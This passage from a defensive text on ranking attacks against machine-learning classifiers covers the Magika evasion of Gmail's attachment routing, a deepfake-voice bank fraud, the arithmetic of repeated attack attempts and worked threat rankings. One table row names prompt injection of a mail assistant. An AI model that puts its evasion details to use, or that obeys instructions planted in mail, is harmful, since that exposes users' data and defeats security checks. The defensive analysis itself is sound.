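The best counterexample is an attack on Gmail. Gmail's advanced malware scanners are slow and specialised, so faster programs first identify each attachment's type and send it to the right scanner. One of these programs was Magika, a neural network that Google had published. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used gradients to make Magika mistake one file type for another, so that Gmail would send malware to the wrong scanner (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

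They changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF. With at most 13 changed bytes, they misled Magika in 90% of cases. Four things made this method cheaper than hiding the malware from the specialised scanner:

- The published network was identical to the one in Gmail, so the researchers could calculate everything on their own computers.
- However large the file, Magika read only 1,536 bytes of it: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.
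- Most common file types have plenty of bytes that an attacker can change freely, and no person looks at them.
- A single mistake by Magika could keep the file away from the scanner most likely to recognise it.

The 90% success rate is against Magika alone. To show that the attack could work on all of Gmail, the team used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The message then reached a second account they controlled. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but many victims would not have known what to do with it. Google had given permission for the test, and the researchers reported no criminal use of the method.

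The team then looked for a defence strong enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system. Retraining the network and keeping the new version private cut the attack's success rate with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of that drop by training several substitutes for the network. Training the network on altered files helped only against small changes, and reduced its accuracy on normal files from 99% to below 90% when the training allowed for 15 changed bytes. The best defence was to scramble the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the network. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

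This case fits the rule about the easiest route, because publishing the network had made a difficult kind of attack easy. Nasr and colleagues kept their attack code private so that criminals could not reuse it, which also means an attacker has to do more work. The secret key doesn't stop someone who steals the private network or can send it a very large number of test files.

### A €95 million fraud that avoided the classifiers

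In February 2026, fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using an AI copy of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to send the money, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

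Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally. The account details came in emails that appeared to be from the lawyer's firm. The amount was normal for such a deal.

| Step | Classifier that might have stopped it | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message | None, since a company's email filter doesn't see it | The chairman believed it |
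| Phone call | A detector of artificial voices, if the bank had one | The chairman recognised the voice |
| Emails with account details | The email filter | They reached him |
| Transfers | Payment monitoring | The bank noticed irregularities after the money had left |

Face recognition played no part, and the email filter was the only classifier the fraudsters clearly had to get past. They needed to do so only after they had persuaded the chairman. If the filter had blocked their emails, they could have sent the account numbers by WhatsApp, so a better one would have made little difference.

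With this much money at stake, the fraudsters could have afforded almost any technical attack, but they chose messages and a phone call. This is one unusually successful case, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. It still shows why a list of attacks should start with how someone could get the money rather than how they could fool the classifier. The bank might have stopped the payment by requiring staff to call the lawyer back on a number already in its files, or by requiring a second approver with the authority to refuse the chairman.

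Payment monitoring reduced the loss. Reuters reports that the bank recovered about €53 million with help from authorities in China, Portugal and Italy, while about €36 million is still missing. Speed mattered because the missing money had passed through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency.

A false face can also be meant to fool a person rather than a face recognition system. Il Post compares the case to a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which an employee grew suspicious of a message about a confidential payment. The fraudsters then invited him to a video conference with a deepfake of the chief financial officer, and the company lost $25 million.

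### Why a 2% success rate can be too high

Laboratories usually report how often an attack succeeds per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
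| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To cut an attacker's chance of getting in from 64% to about 5%, the bank would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt from 2% to 0.1%, or allow two attempts instead of 50.

Whether the 64% matters depends on how many successes the attacker needs. The prankster who wants to embarrass the bank needs only one, while the gang that opens false accounts needs six to break even. At a 2% success rate, the gang would average one success and have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of six or more. The check is therefore good enough against the gang but not against the prankster.

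Attempts are rarely fully independent. Suppose the 2% success rate arises because one fake in 50 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who shows the same fake 50 times still has only a 2% chance of success, but one who makes 50 different fakes has a 64% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. A tester should therefore repeat each successful fake before averaging the results.

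The bank also has to count attempts by more than passport, because a limit of two per passport still gives a gang with 25 passports its 50 attempts. Counting by phone, network address and similar faces too would make the limit harder to get round, though one Vietnamese ring seems to have used a separate phone for each account.

### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or change in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases, though more companies took some of their data from public sources, which an attacker might be able to alter.

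In the survey, 36.5% of respondents did not let outsiders query their systems at all, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of 11 published black-box methods needed. But a method that needs 500 queries also works on every system with a higher limit or no limit, and these made up about a quarter of the total.

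Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media, personal contacts and online groups, and about a quarter of them left at least one question about access unanswered. Fewer than 5% worked in finance or insurance. A bank shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates of its own risk, but it can ask its engineers the same questions. It should ask for specific answers, such as "a copy of the published network" or "a mailbox behind the filter", because researchers use "white-box" both for attackers who have the training data and for attackers who don't.

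### A worked ranking

The two tables below rank attacks on an imaginary mail provider and an imaginary bank by the harm they are likely to do in a year. The costs come from earlier sections where possible, and the rest are guesses. "Present control" means whatever currently hinders the attacker.

For the mail provider:

| Who gains | Attack | Access needed | Cost | Present control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
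| 1. Payment fraudster | A tailored request to pay a new account | The victim's address | About 3 cents per message | Sender checks, which he can often pass | Send mock requests to volunteers and count the warnings |
| 2. Phisher or pill seller | Text reworded by a language model | A mailbox behind the filter | 0.17 cents per version | Links, sender history and user reports | Reword last month's blocked spam and see what still stops it |
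| 3. Data thief | Instructions to a mail assistant | The victim's address | Almost nothing | The assistant asks before sending data | Plant harmless instructions in test mail |
| 4. Spam group | False "not spam" votes | Thousands of accounts | 10 cents to $1 per account | The filter ignores votes from new accounts | Add false votes to a copy of the filter |
| 5. Malware sender | Calculated changes to an attachment | A copy of the network | Weeks of expert work | The provider keeps the network private | Attack a copy with full knowledge of it |

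For the bank's selfie check:

| Who gains | Attack | Access needed | Cost | Present control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launderer | Pays people to pass the check themselves | Willing account holders | $20–39 or more per person | Limits on new accounts | Have testers open real accounts and move money suspiciously |
| 2. Account thief | Gets the help desk to register his face | The customer's personal details | A few phone calls | Security questions | Have staff pose as customers |
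| 3. Fraud gang | Injects a face swap | Its own device and stolen documents | $2,000, then $20 per attempt | Device attestation | Test injection through the app and the website |
| 4. Opportunist | Shows a photograph or a screen | A stolen document | $20 per attempt | Liveness check | Try at least 150 fakes of each type, including in dim light |
| 5. Thief with one rich target | Wears a mask | Detailed pictures of the victim | $150 or more | Liveness check | Try a few good masks |

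The mail provider ranks payment fraud first because one successful fraud can cost a victim more than thousands of pill advertisements. Reworded spam costs less per message to send, but it does only a little harm to each of many people. The provider ranks false votes lower because the group has to buy accounts before it earns anything.

Most of the tests involve the whole system, since that is what an attacker has to beat. Testers should therefore send reworded spam from a new domain to a normal mailbox, not straight to the text classifier.

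The bank's ranking is based on these invented figures. The harm includes losses to people outside the bank, such as victims of phone fraud whose money passes through a false account.

| Attack | Attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account holder | 300 | 90% | $2,000 | $540,000 |
| Help desk | 60 | 25% | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Injected face swap | 500 | 20% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
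| Photograph or screen | 2,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Mask | 2 | 20% | $50,000 | $20,000 |

Photographs and screens account for most attempts and would dominate any report of blocked attacks, but they rank fourth in harm. The paid account holders would hardly appear in the bank's logs, because they pass every check.

The table leaves out patterned glasses because asking customers to take off their glasses takes almost no effort, so the bank can do it without first estimating how many people would try this attack.

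### How one new fact changes the order

Suppose an employee discovers that customers whose cameras don't work can upload a stored picture instead. Nobody included this in the threat model because the bank added the option to help a few people with old phones. The gang can now upload a picture that blends one of its members' faces with the face on the document, without injecting anything. If this works 68% of the time, as the merged faces did in Hong Kong, 500 attempts a year would do $680,000 of harm, which moves the gang's attack from third place to first. The real figure could be higher, because people without the equipment for injection could now try it too.

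The best order for repairs can differ from the ranking by harm. The bank can remove the upload option in a day and send the few affected customers to a branch. Catching paid account holders requires new monitoring and more staff, and will take months. The bank should start that work now, but remove the upload option first because doing so prevents a lot of harm for little money.

The mail provider's ranking might change if its engineers published the network that sorts attachments. An attacker could then download the network for the fifth attack instead of stealing a copy, as happened with Magika. If the network also decides which scanner checks each file, the attack could move above false votes in the ranking until the provider installs a different version. Publishing a network that isn't used for this routing would hardly change the ranking.

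### When to revise the ranking

A yearly review would miss most changes of this kind. Certain events should prompt a new look straight away:

- Someone adds a way into the system or a way around a check, such as the upload option.
- The operator attaches a new decision to the classifier's output, such as letting customers reset a password with their face.
- A law or a price changes what an error is worth, as Vietnam's rule on large transfers did for face checks.
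- Somebody publishes a model, an attack tool or a trick that others can copy.
- A fraud succeeds, even if it never touched the classifier.

The operator can also work out in advance how much a figure would have to change to alter the ranking. In the bank's table, injected face swaps would overtake the help desk if their success rate rose from 20% to more than 30%. If the liveness check began to accept more than 5% of photographs and screens, those attacks would overtake face swaps at their current 20%. Loosening the check to help customers in dim rooms could easily cause that, so the operator should test again after any change to the threshold.

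A fall in blocked attacks should prompt a review as much as a rise. The attackers may have given up or found a method that the system doesn't detect. To find out which, the bank can check a random sample of accepted accounts, and the mail provider can check delivered messages that volunteers agree to share.
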